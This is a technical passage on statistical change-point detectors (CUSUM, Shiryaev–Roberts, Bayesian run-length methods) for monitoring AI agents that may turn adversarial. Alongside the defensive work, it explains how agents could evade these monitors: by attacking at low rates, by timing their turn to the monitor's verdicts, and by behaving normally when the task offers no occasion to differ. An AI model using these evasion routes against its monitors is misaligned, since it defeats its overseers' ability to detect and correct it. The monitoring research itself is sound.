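Removing the lower limit and letting the total run on doesn't help much, because the longer the agent cooperates, the longer its later bad behaviour goes undetected. The total falls by 0.094 per step while the agent cooperates, so after 200 steps it is about −19. Once the agent turns, the total rises by 0.140 per step and takes about 134 steps to return to zero and another 33 to reach 4.55. After 1,000 cooperative steps, reaching 4.55 would take about 700 steps.

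### Restarting the test

Page's solution was to start a new SPRT each time the old one ends in "cooperative". With a lower limit of −2.99, though, an agent that turns just before a restart still begins up to three nats in arrears, which costs about 21 steps. Page therefore suggested a lower limit of zero. Any total that would fall below zero starts again at zero, and only the upper limit *h* can end the monitoring. Writing *Z*ₙ for the log-likelihood ratio of step *n*, the rule is

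*W*₀ = 0

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ)

alarm at the first *n* for which *W*ₙ ≥ *h*

This is CUSUM. The detector has to store only one number, and each step takes one addition and one comparison.

Two other methods give the same rule. The first takes the running total from the previous subsection and subtracts its lowest value so far, so that a long fall no longer matters. The second treats the change point as unknown, calculates the total log-likelihood ratio from every possible change point up to the present, and takes the largest. Basseville and Nikiforov's chapter shows that all three are equivalent. The second method also estimates when the agent turned, which is the first step after *W* was last at zero. An investigator can begin reading the record there.

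For yes-or-no verdicts the arithmetic simplifies further. A flagged step counts 1.386/0.172 = 8.07 times as much as an unflagged one, so a close approximation in whole numbers is:

- add 8 for a flagged step;
- subtract 1 for an unflagged step;
- never go below 0;
- raise an alarm at 54.

One unit is about 0.17 nats, so the alarm threshold is about 9.3 nats. The table shows the total over 12 steps, with 1 marking a flagged step and 0 an unflagged one.

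| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 29 | 37 | 36 | 44 |

The total ends at 44, ten short of an alarm. One more flagged step would bring it to 52, and a second would raise an alarm by bringing it to 60. If the agent turned, the best estimate of the change point is step 3. The rule of three flags in a row would raise no alarm on this record. The SPRT would already have declared the agent turned at step 9, when its total reached 4.69. CUSUM needs a limit about twice as high because each of its frequent restarts is another chance for a false alarm. With a limit of 4.55, CUSUM would raise a false alarm roughly every 1,800 steps.

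Hospitals have used this form of CUSUM for years. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud in Sparse Rating* (2026) names surgery as its first major field of application, where Stefan Steiner and colleagues tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable baseline. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the same two logarithms as weights, with deaths in place of flags. A risk-adjusted version adds less to the total when a very ill patient dies than when a healthy one does. An agent monitor could similarly add less for a flagged deletion, since it flags deletions more often even when they are innocent.

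Many hospitals instead plot a running sum of expected minus actual deaths, with no floor. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared this chart with the risk-adjusted CUSUM in simulations and found the CUSUM much better at detecting changes in the rate of adverse events. They recommend that hospitals that want to keep the older chart run a CUSUM in the background to generate the alarms.

### How long CUSUM takes

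After the change, the total rises on average by 0.20 × 8 − 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 units per step. By Wald's identity, it reaches the limit after about 67 steps (54/0.8, or 9.36/0.140 in nats). Before the change, the total moves on average by 0.05 × 8 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.55 units per step, so it keeps returning to zero.

The division leaves out two effects. The last flagged step takes the total past 54 by 2.6 units on average, which lengthens the delay. The floor shortens the delay by keeping out about 5.4 units of early losses that an ordinary sum would include. Allowing for both gives a mean delay of about 64 steps, so 67 is a slight overestimate.

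Both figures apply if the total is zero when the agent turns. If a few recent false positives have already raised it, the alarm comes sooner.

A fair comparison between CUSUM and the block rule requires equal false-alarm rates. At a limit of 54, CUSUM has an average run length of around 200,000 steps, compared with 23,500 for the block rule (the section on thresholds explains how to calculate these figures). Lowering the limit to 42 reduces the average run length to about 26,000 steps. CUSUM's mean delay is then about 49 steps, roughly half that of the block rule, even though both use the same verdicts.

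### Lorden's criterion and Moustakides' theorem

Whether another rule could do even better depends on how one scores a detector, because the delay varies with the change point and with the verdicts that came before it. No detector has the shortest delay for every change point. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at step 201 whatever the verdicts would have no delay for an agent that turned at step 201, but would be useless for one that turned at step 202.

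In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) scores a detector by its worst-case mean delay, which is the largest mean delay over every possible change point and every possible history of verdicts before it. Under this criterion, the best detector is the one with the smallest worst-case mean delay among all detectors whose average run length is at least γ.

CUSUM's worst-case delay occurs when its total is zero just before the agent turns, because the total can never fall below zero and so can never be further from the limit. The total also starts at zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection* that one can therefore measure the worst-case delay by simulating an agent that is adversarial from the first step, without searching through change points and histories.

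Lorden analysed CUSUM as a series of SPRTs, one starting at every step, each with an upper limit *h* and no lower limit. CUSUM raises an alarm when any of these tests first reaches its limit. If the agent never turns, each test has a probability of at most e^−*h* of ever reaching its limit, by the same argument that produced Wald's limits. Lorden proved that the average wait for an alarm is then at least e^*h* steps, so a limit of ln γ is enough to guarantee an average run length of at least γ. For γ = 10,000, this limit is 9.21 nats, or just under 54 units.

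The delay is at most that of the test that started at the change point, which takes about *h* divided by the information per step. Lorden also proved the lower bound that Itkin used as a benchmark. For large γ, no detector that meets the false-alarm requirement can have a worst-case delay much below ln γ divided by the information per step. With γ = 10,000, this is 66 steps. The ratio of CUSUM's delay to the bound approaches 1 as γ grows.

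The formula holds only to leading order, and the terms it omits can be fairly large at realistic values. The limit of 54 guarantees an average run length of 10,000, but the actual average is about 200,000. For a run length of 200,000, the formula gives a delay of 87 steps, yet CUSUM takes only 64. This doesn't contradict the bound, which omits any constant that stays fixed as γ grows, and here that constant is more than 20 steps. The formula shows how the delay depends on the information and the false-alarm rate, but it can be wrong as a strict minimum for a particular detector.

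In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986), Moustakides proved without approximation that CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay for any required finite average run length, provided its limit is set to meet that requirement exactly. When the totals are whole numbers, only some average run lengths can be met exactly, and the theorem applies directly to those. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) credits Ya'acov Ritov with a second proof in 1990, by a different method.

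Both results assume that the verdicts are independent, that each side of the change point has a single fixed distribution, and that the designer knows both distributions. Lorden's bound also needs the information per step to be positive and finite, and it describes the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides' theorem holds without that limit but keeps the other assumptions. Neither result covers an agent that stops misbehaving. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that average delay may be the wrong thing to minimise when a change is brief and an alarm after it ends is nearly worthless. The probability of an alarm while the change lasts is then a more useful measure. It might suit Vaid's agents, which cheated on one problem and followed the rule on the next.

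In theory, CUSUM can also handle verdicts that are not independent. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's bound to dependent data. Each log-likelihood ratio now measures how much likelier a verdict is after the change than before, given everything in the run so far. CUSUM with these ratios is again optimal to leading order, as long as their average converges to a constant. Xie suggests this formulation for language models. It is hard to apply, because the team has to model how verdicts depend on one another after an agent turns and will probably have few examples to learn from.

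Another criticism of Lorden's worst case, made in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), is that it is too pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful verdicts before the change. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder version in 1985 that averages over the earlier verdicts and takes the worst case only over the change point. The milder version seems more natural for industrial machinery, because when a bearing cracks does not depend on the detector's earlier verdicts, whereas an agent might choose to turn when those verdicts make detection slowest. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later result by Moustakides that makes the difference between the two criteria precise. Lorden's criterion corresponds to an adversary who sees all the observations and picks the change point to maximize the delay. Pollak's corresponds to an adversary who knows how the detector performs but cannot see the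 observations.

An agent that could read its monitor's verdicts would fit Lorden's description, and CUSUM is the best defence against such an agent choosing when to turn adversarial. However, the theorem assumes the adversary chooses only the timing, while a real one can also choose how often to attack.

### When the assumed flag rate is wrong

The weights +8 and −1 are based on a flag rate of 20% for a turned agent. If the true rate is *q*, the total changes by an average of 8*q* − (1 − *q*) = 9*q* − 1 units per step. This is zero when *q* is 1 in 9, or 11.1%, which corresponds to an attack rate of about 8%. The total climbs on average if *q* is higher, but if *q* is lower it drifts down, and only a chance cluster of flags can trigger an alarm, as with an innocent agent.

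| True flag rate | Attack rate | Average movement per step | Mean steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | +0.80 | 64 |
| 15% | 13% | +0.35 | 130 |
| 12.5% | 10% | +0.125 | 240 |
| 11.1% | 8% | 0 | 400 |
| 10% | 7% | −0.10 | 730 |
| 6.5% | 2% | −0.415 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 0 | −0.55 | around 200,000 |

The delay rises steeply but does not jump at the break-even rate. The patient agent from the first section, which attacks on 2% of its steps, would run for about 20,000 steps before the alarm. Part of that delay is unavoidable because the agent's verdicts carry only 0.0022 nats each. Even a CUSUM tuned exactly to 6.5% would need about 4,200 steps for a guaranteed run length of 10,000.

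A rate higher than expected is much less of a problem. At 35%, the alarm comes after about 26 steps. A detector built for 35% would be a little faster, but the difference would matter to few teams.

The zero row also shows what happens when a team chooses the amount to subtract without reference to the change it wants to detect. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for catching users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules over several messages, feeds a risk score for each message into a CUSUM. It converts the score to log-odds and subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations. According to the paper, the total should then stay near zero in a harmless conversation. But subtracting the harmless average makes the average movement zero, and because the total cannot go below its floor, it wanders upwards. In the running example, a total with no average movement reaches 54 after about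 400 steps, compared with around 200,000 when it has a proper downward drift. This may do little harm in a ten-message conversation, but it would matter a great deal over a long agent run. The amount to subtract should lie between the averages before and after the change. The paper also cites Moustakides' theorem in support of the method, but the theorem covers sums of log-likelihood ratios, not general risk scores.

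Some teams have no examples of turned agents, so they cannot estimate a flag rate after the change. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses only healthy runs. Its monitor predicts each step from the ones before, using a small network with mostly random, untrained connections. A CUSUM then adds up the prediction errors, because an agent drifting slowly off course remains predictable from one step to the next and no single error is large enough to notice. The paper sets the threshold on further healthy runs. Such a detector can work well, but none of the optimality results apply to it, since the prediction error need not be proportional to the evidence that an agent has turned.

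A designer can tune CUSUM to the smallest change worth detecting. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) supports this approach. It shows that if the distributions before and after the change lie within known ranges, then under certain conditions the CUSUM built for the pair that is hardest to tell apart has the smallest worst-case delay. For yes-or-no verdicts, that pair is the highest plausible flag rate before the change and the lowest plausible rate after it.

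The guarantee makes detection slower in the easier cases. Suppose the team keeps the pre-change rate at 5% and tunes for a post-change rate of 10%. A flagged step then adds 0.693 nats, an unflagged one subtracts 0.054, and the break-even rate falls to about 7%. With a limit of 9.21 nats, the delay falls from 730 steps to roughly 400 at a true rate of 10%, but rises from 64 to 97 at 20%.

### Covering many flag rates at once

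A detector can cover many possible flag rates instead of just one. Wald had already suggested two ways to do this for his own test. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) uses the flag rate that best fits the recent verdicts. A mixture statistic averages the likelihood ratios over a range of rates, using weights the team fixes in advance. Lorden applied the GLR to change detection in 1971, and Pollak and David Siegmund applied mixtures to it in 1975.

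Suppose that *k* of the verdicts since a possible change point are flags and *m* are not. For a mixture over flag rates *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that add up to 1, the statistic is

sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ · (*q*ᵢ/0.05)^*k* · ((1 − *q*ᵢ)/0.95)^*m*

The detector calculates this for every possible change point and raises an alarm when the largest value reaches γ. Its average run length is then at least γ, as it is for CUSUM with a limit of ln γ.

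We can see the difference in the 12 verdicts above. From step 3 onwards, the verdicts contain six flags and four unflagged steps. We consider three possible flag rates and weight them equally.

| Assumed flag rate | Likelihood ratio, steps 3–12 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 |
| 20% | 2,060 |
| 40% | 41,700 |
| Average of the three | 14,600 |

With γ = 10,000, the mixture monitor raises an alarm at step 12. A CUSUM tuned to 20% does not, because its ratio is only 2,060 at that point. The example favors the mixture, since half of the steps are flagged and one of the mixture's three rates, 40%, is close to that.

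When the single assumed rate is correct, the mixture is slightly slower. The average is at least a third of any one of the three ratios, so the mixture monitor needs at most ln 3 = 1.1 nats more evidence than a detector set to the correct rate. This adds at most about eight steps at a rate of 20%, and about 53 at 10%, where the delay is already several hundred steps. Each extra rate in the mixture reduces the weight on the others, but the extra evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rates.

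The GLR needs no weights, but it exaggerates the evidence from short chance runs of flags, because it always uses the flag rate that makes the evidence against the agent strongest. A single flagged step gives a ratio of 20 if the assumed flag rate can be as high as 100%, compared with 4 at the usual 20%. The team has to compensate with a somewhat higher limit, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe Lorden's formula for that limit as "usually overly pessimistic". To leading order, the GLR and the mixture both attain Lorden's bound for every flag rate they cover, as a test designed for the true rate would.

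Neither has a recursion as simple as CUSUM's. The detector has to keep counts for every possible change point, so the computation per step grows with the length of the run. Lai showed that a window of recent change points is enough if one chooses its length carefully. For agents that take a few hundred steps, the full calculation takes almost no compute compared with a single call to the monitor.

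Evidence on real agent records is thin so far. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, through a monitor with one fixed assumption and through a mixture monitor. In 48 runs of four tasks each, the agents averaged 2.00 violations per run when nothing stopped them. The fixed monitor stopped 31 runs with a mean delay of 2.68 tasks, and the mixture monitor stopped 25 with a mean delay of 2.36. These averages leave out the runs that ended before any alarm, 17 for the fixed monitor and 23 for the mixture, so the shorter delay does not show that the mixture monitor detects faster. Each monitor prevented 0.44 violations per run, about a fifth of the total. In a second set of 50 runs with eight tasks each, the fixed monitor prevented only 0.18 of 1.72 violations per run,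 and the mixture monitor 0.14. Optimality for large γ is of little use in a run of four or eight tasks, which may end before either monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

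## Bayesian change-point detection

After the 12 verdicts in the last section, the CUSUM total stood at 44. To work out how likely it is that the agent has turned, a reviewer also needs to know how likely agents are to turn in the first place. Bayesian methods include this as a prior probability.

### Shiryaev's rule

In Shiryaev's formulation, an agent that is still cooperative has the same small chance, ρ, of turning at every step. The detector calculates the posterior probability that the agent has already turned, given the verdicts so far, and raises an alarm when this probability reaches a threshold. Suppose the verdicts are independent, the team knows ρ, p₀ and p₁, and the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and *c* for each step of delay. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of Lai's work, this rule then minimizes the expected total penalty when the threshold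 is chosen correctly.

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the agent has turned divided by the probability that it has not. Before each verdict, a fraction ρ of the "not turned" probability moves to "turned", which changes the odds from *O* to (*O* + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The verdict then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio *L*, which is 4 for a flagged step and 0.842 for an unflagged one. So

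*O*₀ = 0

*O*ₙ = (*O*ₙ₋₁ + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × *L*ₙ

and the posterior probability is *O*ₙ/(1 + *O*ₙ). With ρ at 1 in 1,000, the 12 verdicts give the following.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Posterior | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 14% | 12% | 36% | 69% | 65% | 88% |

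One more flagged step would raise the posterior to 97%. A long run of unflagged steps lowers it only to about 0.5%, because each step adds a new chance that the agent has turned. The prior therefore has the same effect as CUSUM's floor at zero.

If the prior and the flag rates are correct, an alarm limit of 95% means that at most 5% of alarms are false. Halme and Koivunen (2026) give a short proof in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. Whatever verdicts led to an alarm, the chance that the agent is still cooperative when it is raised is at most 5%, so the average over all alarms is also at most 5%.

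### Letting the prior vanish

Dividing the odds by ρ and letting ρ shrink towards zero gives a statistic with no prior in it:

*R*₀ = 0

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × *L*ₙ

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the sum of the likelihood ratios for every possible change point, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit *A*. For the 12 verdicts, the sum is 7,409, and its largest term is 2,060, for a change at step 3. Changes at steps 1 to 3 together account for 71% of the sum, and changes at steps 4 to 6 for another 25%. When the prior probability of a change is very small, these percentages are also the probabilities that the agent turned during those steps, given that it turned.

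While the agent is cooperative, each verdict has an average likelihood ratio of 1 (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842), so *R* grows by 1 per step on average. The average run length before a false alarm, which is the average number of steps *R* takes to reach *A*, is therefore at least *A*.

Pollak and Alexander Tartakovsky proved in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) that, for a required average run length, this rule minimises the sum of the expected delays over all possible change points. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* explains that the same rule is also best when the detector restarts after each false alarm and the change comes long after the first few false alarms. This setting matches a permanently deployed agent whose overseers investigate each alarm and then let the agent continue.

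Halme and Koivunen simulated CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's rule, with priors of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, all set to an average run length of 1,000. The data had Gaussian noise and a mean that shifted from 0 to 0.5. Every rule was slowest when the change came at the first observation, and CUSUM had the shortest delay in that case, consistent with Moustakides' theorem. For later changes, the other three were faster than CUSUM. A team that expects agents to become adversarial well into a run therefore has some reason to prefer them.

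### When nobody knows the prior

The posterior depends heavily on the chance that an agent will turn at a given step, which no one can measure. The table shows the same calculation on the 12 verdicts with four priors.

| Prior chance per step | Implied chance of turning within 200 steps | Posterior after 12 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 43% |
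| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 7% |

The same record can thus justify near certainty or only a small suspicion, depending on the prior. The middle column helps rule out some priors, since nobody would deploy an agent that turned in 87% of its runs. The rough 2% share from Zhang's coding sessions corresponds to a prior of about 1 in 10,000 per step in runs of 200 steps. With that prior, the agent is still slightly more likely to be cooperative than not.

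The prior has much less influence on when the alarm comes. The posterior odds are almost exactly ρ times *R*, so a threshold on the posterior amounts to a threshold on *R*. A team that assumes ρ is 1 in 1,000 and raises an alarm at a posterior of 95% does so when *R* reaches about 19,000. A team that assumes 1 in 100,000 but raises an alarm at 16% would do so after practically the same verdicts. If the posterior threshold is fixed, making the prior ten times smaller delays the alarm by about 16 steps (ln 10 divided by 0.140 nats per step). Setting a CUSUM threshold involves an equivalent choice, but without an explicit prior.

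How to interpret an alarm depends on the prior. With the limit on *R* at 19,000, a cooperative agent causes a false alarm about once in 30,000 steps. If agents really turn once in 1,000 steps, around 3% of alarms are false. If they turn once in 100,000 steps, about three quarters are false, even though the detector still reports at least a 95% probability that the agent has turned. A team unsure of its prior can use the posterior to rank cases for review, but shouldn't treat the posterior as the actual probability.

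A team may know more about when an agent is likely to turn than about how often agents turn. An injected instruction can only take effect once the agent has read it, so steps that bring in outside text should have a higher prior. The recursion allows a different ρ at each step. Suppose the team sets the prior to 1 in 100 at step 6, when the agent opens an unfamiliar web page, and to 1 in 100,000 at every other step. The posterior after the 12 verdicts is then 88% instead of 7%.

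Shiryaev's rule is optimal to leading order under a wide range of priors, provided the change point does not depend on the verdicts. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* reports no known optimality result for change points that do. An agent that waits for a favourable moment may well violate this independence assumption.

### Adams and MacKay's run lengths

Shiryaev's rule still needs the flag rate after the change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) removed that requirement with a method that tracks the run length, the number of steps since the last change. Fearnhead and Liu independently published the same calculation that year.

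For every possible run length *r*, the detector stores a probability and a count of the flagged and unflagged steps in that run. It processes a new verdict in four stages:

1. For each *r*, calculate the probability that a run with those counts would produce this verdict.
2. Growth: multiply the probability of *r* by this number and by 1 − *H*. The result belongs to run length *r* + 1.
3. Reset: multiply the probability of each *r* by the same number and by *H*, and add up the results. The total belongs to run length 0.
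4. Divide everything by the overall sum so that the probabilities add up to 1, and update the counts.

The hazard function *H* is the chance that a run ends now, given its length *r* so far. If *H* is constant, it equals Shiryaev's ρ. An *H* that rises with *r* would suit an agent that becomes more likely to turn the longer it works.

The first stage is where the unknown flag rate comes in. The usual choice for yes-or-no verdicts is the beta-Bernoulli model, which gives each run its own flag rate and starts with a beta distribution over the possible values. In its simplest form every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first. After *k* flagged and *m* unflagged steps, the chance that the next step is flagged is

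(*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 2)

The predicted probability of a flag is therefore 1/2 at the start of a new run, 2/3 after one flag and 3/4 after two, without anyone having to specify p₁.

Suppose an agent has worked for 1,000 steps with 50 flags, *H* is 0.001, and the detector assigns a probability of 99.9% to the old run and 0.1% to a new one. The next step is flagged. The probability of a flag was 51/1,002, or 0.0509, under the old run and 0.5 under the new one. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.999 × 0.0509 = 0.0508 for the old run and 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 for the new one. After dividing each product by their sum, the updated probabilities are 99.0% for the old run and 1.0% for the new one. A thousandth of each run's probability then moves to a fresh run of length 0.

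| After | Old run continues | New run of 3 | New run of 2 | New run of 1 | Run length 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | – | – | – | 0.1% |
| First flag | 98.9% | – | – | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Second flag | 87.9% | – | 11.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Third flag | 34.1% | 61.2% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Three flags in a row raise the probability of a recent change to 66%, and one unflagged step afterwards lowers it to about 30%. The detector reacts this strongly because its prior for a new run treats flag rates of 20% and 90% as equally likely. On the 12 verdicts, with the old rate fixed at 5%, the posterior is about 99% when the new rate is unknown and 88% when the detector assumes it is 20%. If the true new rate is 20%, not knowing it reduces the evidence for a change by roughly 1.6 nats over 64 steps, which delays the alarm by about 11 steps.

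Every verdict adds one more possible run length, so memory and computation per step grow in proportion to the length of the record. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest run lengths once their combined probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. Average memory and computation per step then depend on the expected run length, so this saves little on an agent that never changes. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses Fearnhead and Liu's alternative, which keeps a random sample of run lengths with a fixed maximum size. *Bagel* (2026) merges the distributions for different run lengths. These approximations are unnecessary for a record of a few hundred steps.

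Pruning can prevent the detector from ever finding a change if the hazard is very small. If the software deletes every run length whose probability is below 0.0001, and *H* is 1 in 100,000, it deletes each new run before any verdict can raise its probability.

### Which number should raise the alarm

Adams and MacKay designed their method to predict the next observation. They show run-length distributions for drilling measurements, stock returns and coal-mining disasters but don't define an alarm, so users have had to choose one. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026) describes the detector as signaling a change when the probability of run length 0 exceeds a threshold.

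That does not work with Adams and MacKay's algorithm and a constant hazard. At each step, the same fraction *H* of every run length's probability moves to run length 0, so the probability of run length 0 is always exactly *H*, as the last column of the table shows. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* uses a slightly different formula, which counts the newest observation as part of the new run. With that formula, the probability of run length 0 responds to the data, but only to one observation at a time. In the example, a flag would raise it from 0.1% to about 1%.

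The total probability of all runs that began after some trusted point is a better choice because it accumulates evidence, but it still rises after any change, including an improvement. In the coal-mining data, fatal explosions became rarer around the time of an 1887 safety law, and the method detects such a fall just as it would a rise. It would also detect a change when an agent finishes a messy clean-up and moves on to routine editing.

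*Bagel* tested a detector on the number of tokens that language models generated for coding requests on Microsoft's Azure service. The detector used one day of traffic, assumed to contain no changes, to set its alarm threshold. Over the next six days, it divided the traffic into four segments, with boundaries early on Saturday, on Sunday morning and on Monday morning. There were no labels to check these boundaries against, but they seem mainly to reflect the difference between weekday and weekend traffic.

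An alarm for agents that have turned adversarial should depend on the flag rate as well as the run length. Each run length comes with a distribution over its flag rate, so the detector can calculate the chance that this rate is above a threshold such as 10%. Weighting these chances by the run-length probabilities and adding them up gives the probability that the current flag rate is above the threshold. After the three flags in the example, this probability is again 66%, because the rate is almost certainly below 10% for the old run and above it for the new ones. If the flag rate had dropped instead, the probability would stay near zero. The detector still can't distinguish hostility from a harmless task that triggers many flags.

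A threshold on any of these probabilities does not by itself determine the false-alarm rate, because the probabilities are only as accurate as the hazard and the beta prior. *Change, dependence, and discovery* states that a simple threshold on the posterior is not optimal when the flag rates are unknown, and describes a modified rule by Lai and Haipeng Xing that is optimal in the limit of a small prior. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) notes that earlier work on Bayesian online detection seldom analysed false alarms or delay.

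*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020) filled part of this gap. Its detector raises an alarm and restarts when a run that began later has more weight than the one that began at the last restart. The paper proves bounds on the false-alarm rate and the delay that match the best possible, even when the rates before and after the change are unknown. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the result to observations with several categories, which would cover graded verdicts. The guarantees hold only if the user sets a tuning parameter within limits that depend partly on the size of the change.

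### Bayesian detectors and CUSUM

CUSUM's main advantage when the team has no record of agents turning is that it needs no prior for the change point. Shiryaev–Roberts has the same advantage. Shiryaev's rule and the run-length method both need a hazard, the probability that an agent turns at a given step if it hasn't already. However, they can also use information that CUSUM ignores, such as which steps brought in outside text.

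The run-length method handles an unknown flag rate more easily than basic CUSUM or Shiryaev's rule because the beta-Bernoulli formula averages over all possible rates. The mixture monitor in the previous section does the same with a CUSUM-style limit, so a team can get this benefit without a prior for the change point.

CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee applies to an agent that never turns. Shiryaev's rule instead limits the share of alarms that are false, which is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but the limit fails if the prior is wrong. Ordinary run-length detection has neither guarantee until someone calibrates it.

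"88% likely to have turned, probably by step 3" is easier for a reviewer to understand than a CUSUM total of 44, but also easier to misread, because the 88% depends on a prior that the reviewer may not see. A sensible report would give the likelihood ratio from the verdicts separately from the prior, so that a reviewer who disagrees with the prior can substitute another. A CUSUM total is easy to check by adding 8s and subtracting 1s along the record. The run-length method's output is the hardest to audit, because it combines hundreds of overlapping hypotheses into a single percentage.

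### Opponents who switch strategies

*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) tested Bayesian detection on agents that stop cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The learner, BPR+, started with models of three opponent strategies and updated the probability that it faced each one. It never let any of these probabilities fall to zero, which keeps a switch detectable, much as Shiryaev's ρ does.

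In games of 100 rounds, the opponent began with tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) and switched halfway to constant defection. BPR+ detected the switch within three rounds on average, while an older method that compares learned models took more than 30. But this was a far easier problem than monitoring an AI agent. Tit-for-tat never defects against a player who always cooperates, so the flag rate in effect rises from 0% to 100% at the switch, and a single unprovoked defection is nearly conclusive.

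The opposite switch, from constant defection to tit-for-tat, was much harder to detect. BPR+ had learned to defect against a constant defector, so an opponent that changed to tit-for-tat copied those defections and its behaviour looked the same. BPR+ could detect the switch only by occasionally cooperating. With this exploration it earned 1.67 points per round, compared with 0.99 without it and 2.0 for a player who knew about every switch. An AI agent that has turned adversarial could similarly go undetected if its current task gives it no occasion to behave differently.

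*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) uses no priors. Its program, DriftER, records whether each prediction of the opponent's next move was right and calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate. It declares a switch when the limit has risen for *n* steps in a row. Every correct prediction lowers the limit, so this takes *n* wrong predictions in a row, and the method amounts to the consecutive-flags rule from the first section.

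DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies*, combined Bayesian learning with a separate test for change. Their learner samples a model of the opponent from its posterior, plays the best response, and resets the posterior to the prior whenever the opponent's action frequencies differ enough between successive blocks of play. They considered using the posterior itself to test for change but lacked the inequalities needed to prove error rates for that test. They simulated games of 100,000 steps in which the opponent went through six phases. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's losses relative to perfect play grew roughly with the square root of time. Without resets, the losses were far larger and grew almost linearly within each phase. In a coordination game, resetting helped less, and a variant that compared posterior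 averages did better.

Those blocks lasted at least 2,500 steps, and the proof allows detection to take two blocks. An AI agent that attacks on 20% of steps would commit about 1,000 harmful acts in 5,000 steps. The proof also assumes long stable phases between switches, as do several related methods reviewed in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024). *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) found that its learner estimated an opponent's cooperativeness less accurately when the opponent switched quickly, because the opponent might change again before the learner had adjusted.

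*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when one agent in a team changes its policy, the observations and rewards of the others change too. A detector that monitors each agent separately could therefore flag an agent that is still cooperating.

There is very little evidence on language-model agents. *Bagel* monitored workload, not conduct. The closest test is the AgentDojo replay in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. Its mixture monitor averages over attack rates, as a Bayesian detector would, but uses no prior for the change point. In two further sets of 50 runs, it stopped as many runs as the fixed monitor, which assumes a 50% attack rate (9 in one set and 22 in the other), but took slightly longer. It prevented 0.18 and 0.42 violations per run, compared with 0.22 and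 0.54 for the fixed monitor. The fixed monitor had the advantage when the true attack rate was close to 50%.

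## Setting the alarm threshold

A CUSUM limit of 54 means little until a team decides how many false alarms it can accept. The team can state this false-alarm budget per step, per run or for a whole fleet of agents. These three figures look very different for the same detector, so a team can easily set a budget that is looser than it sounds.

With an average run length of 10,000 steps, a detector monitoring an agent that works 200 steps per run raises a false alarm about every 50 runs. A company with 1,000 agents that each do one such run a day has 200,000 steps to monitor daily, so it would get about 20 false alarms a day. If its staff can investigate only one a day, the average run length has to be 200,000 steps, which allows a false alarm in about one run in 1,000.

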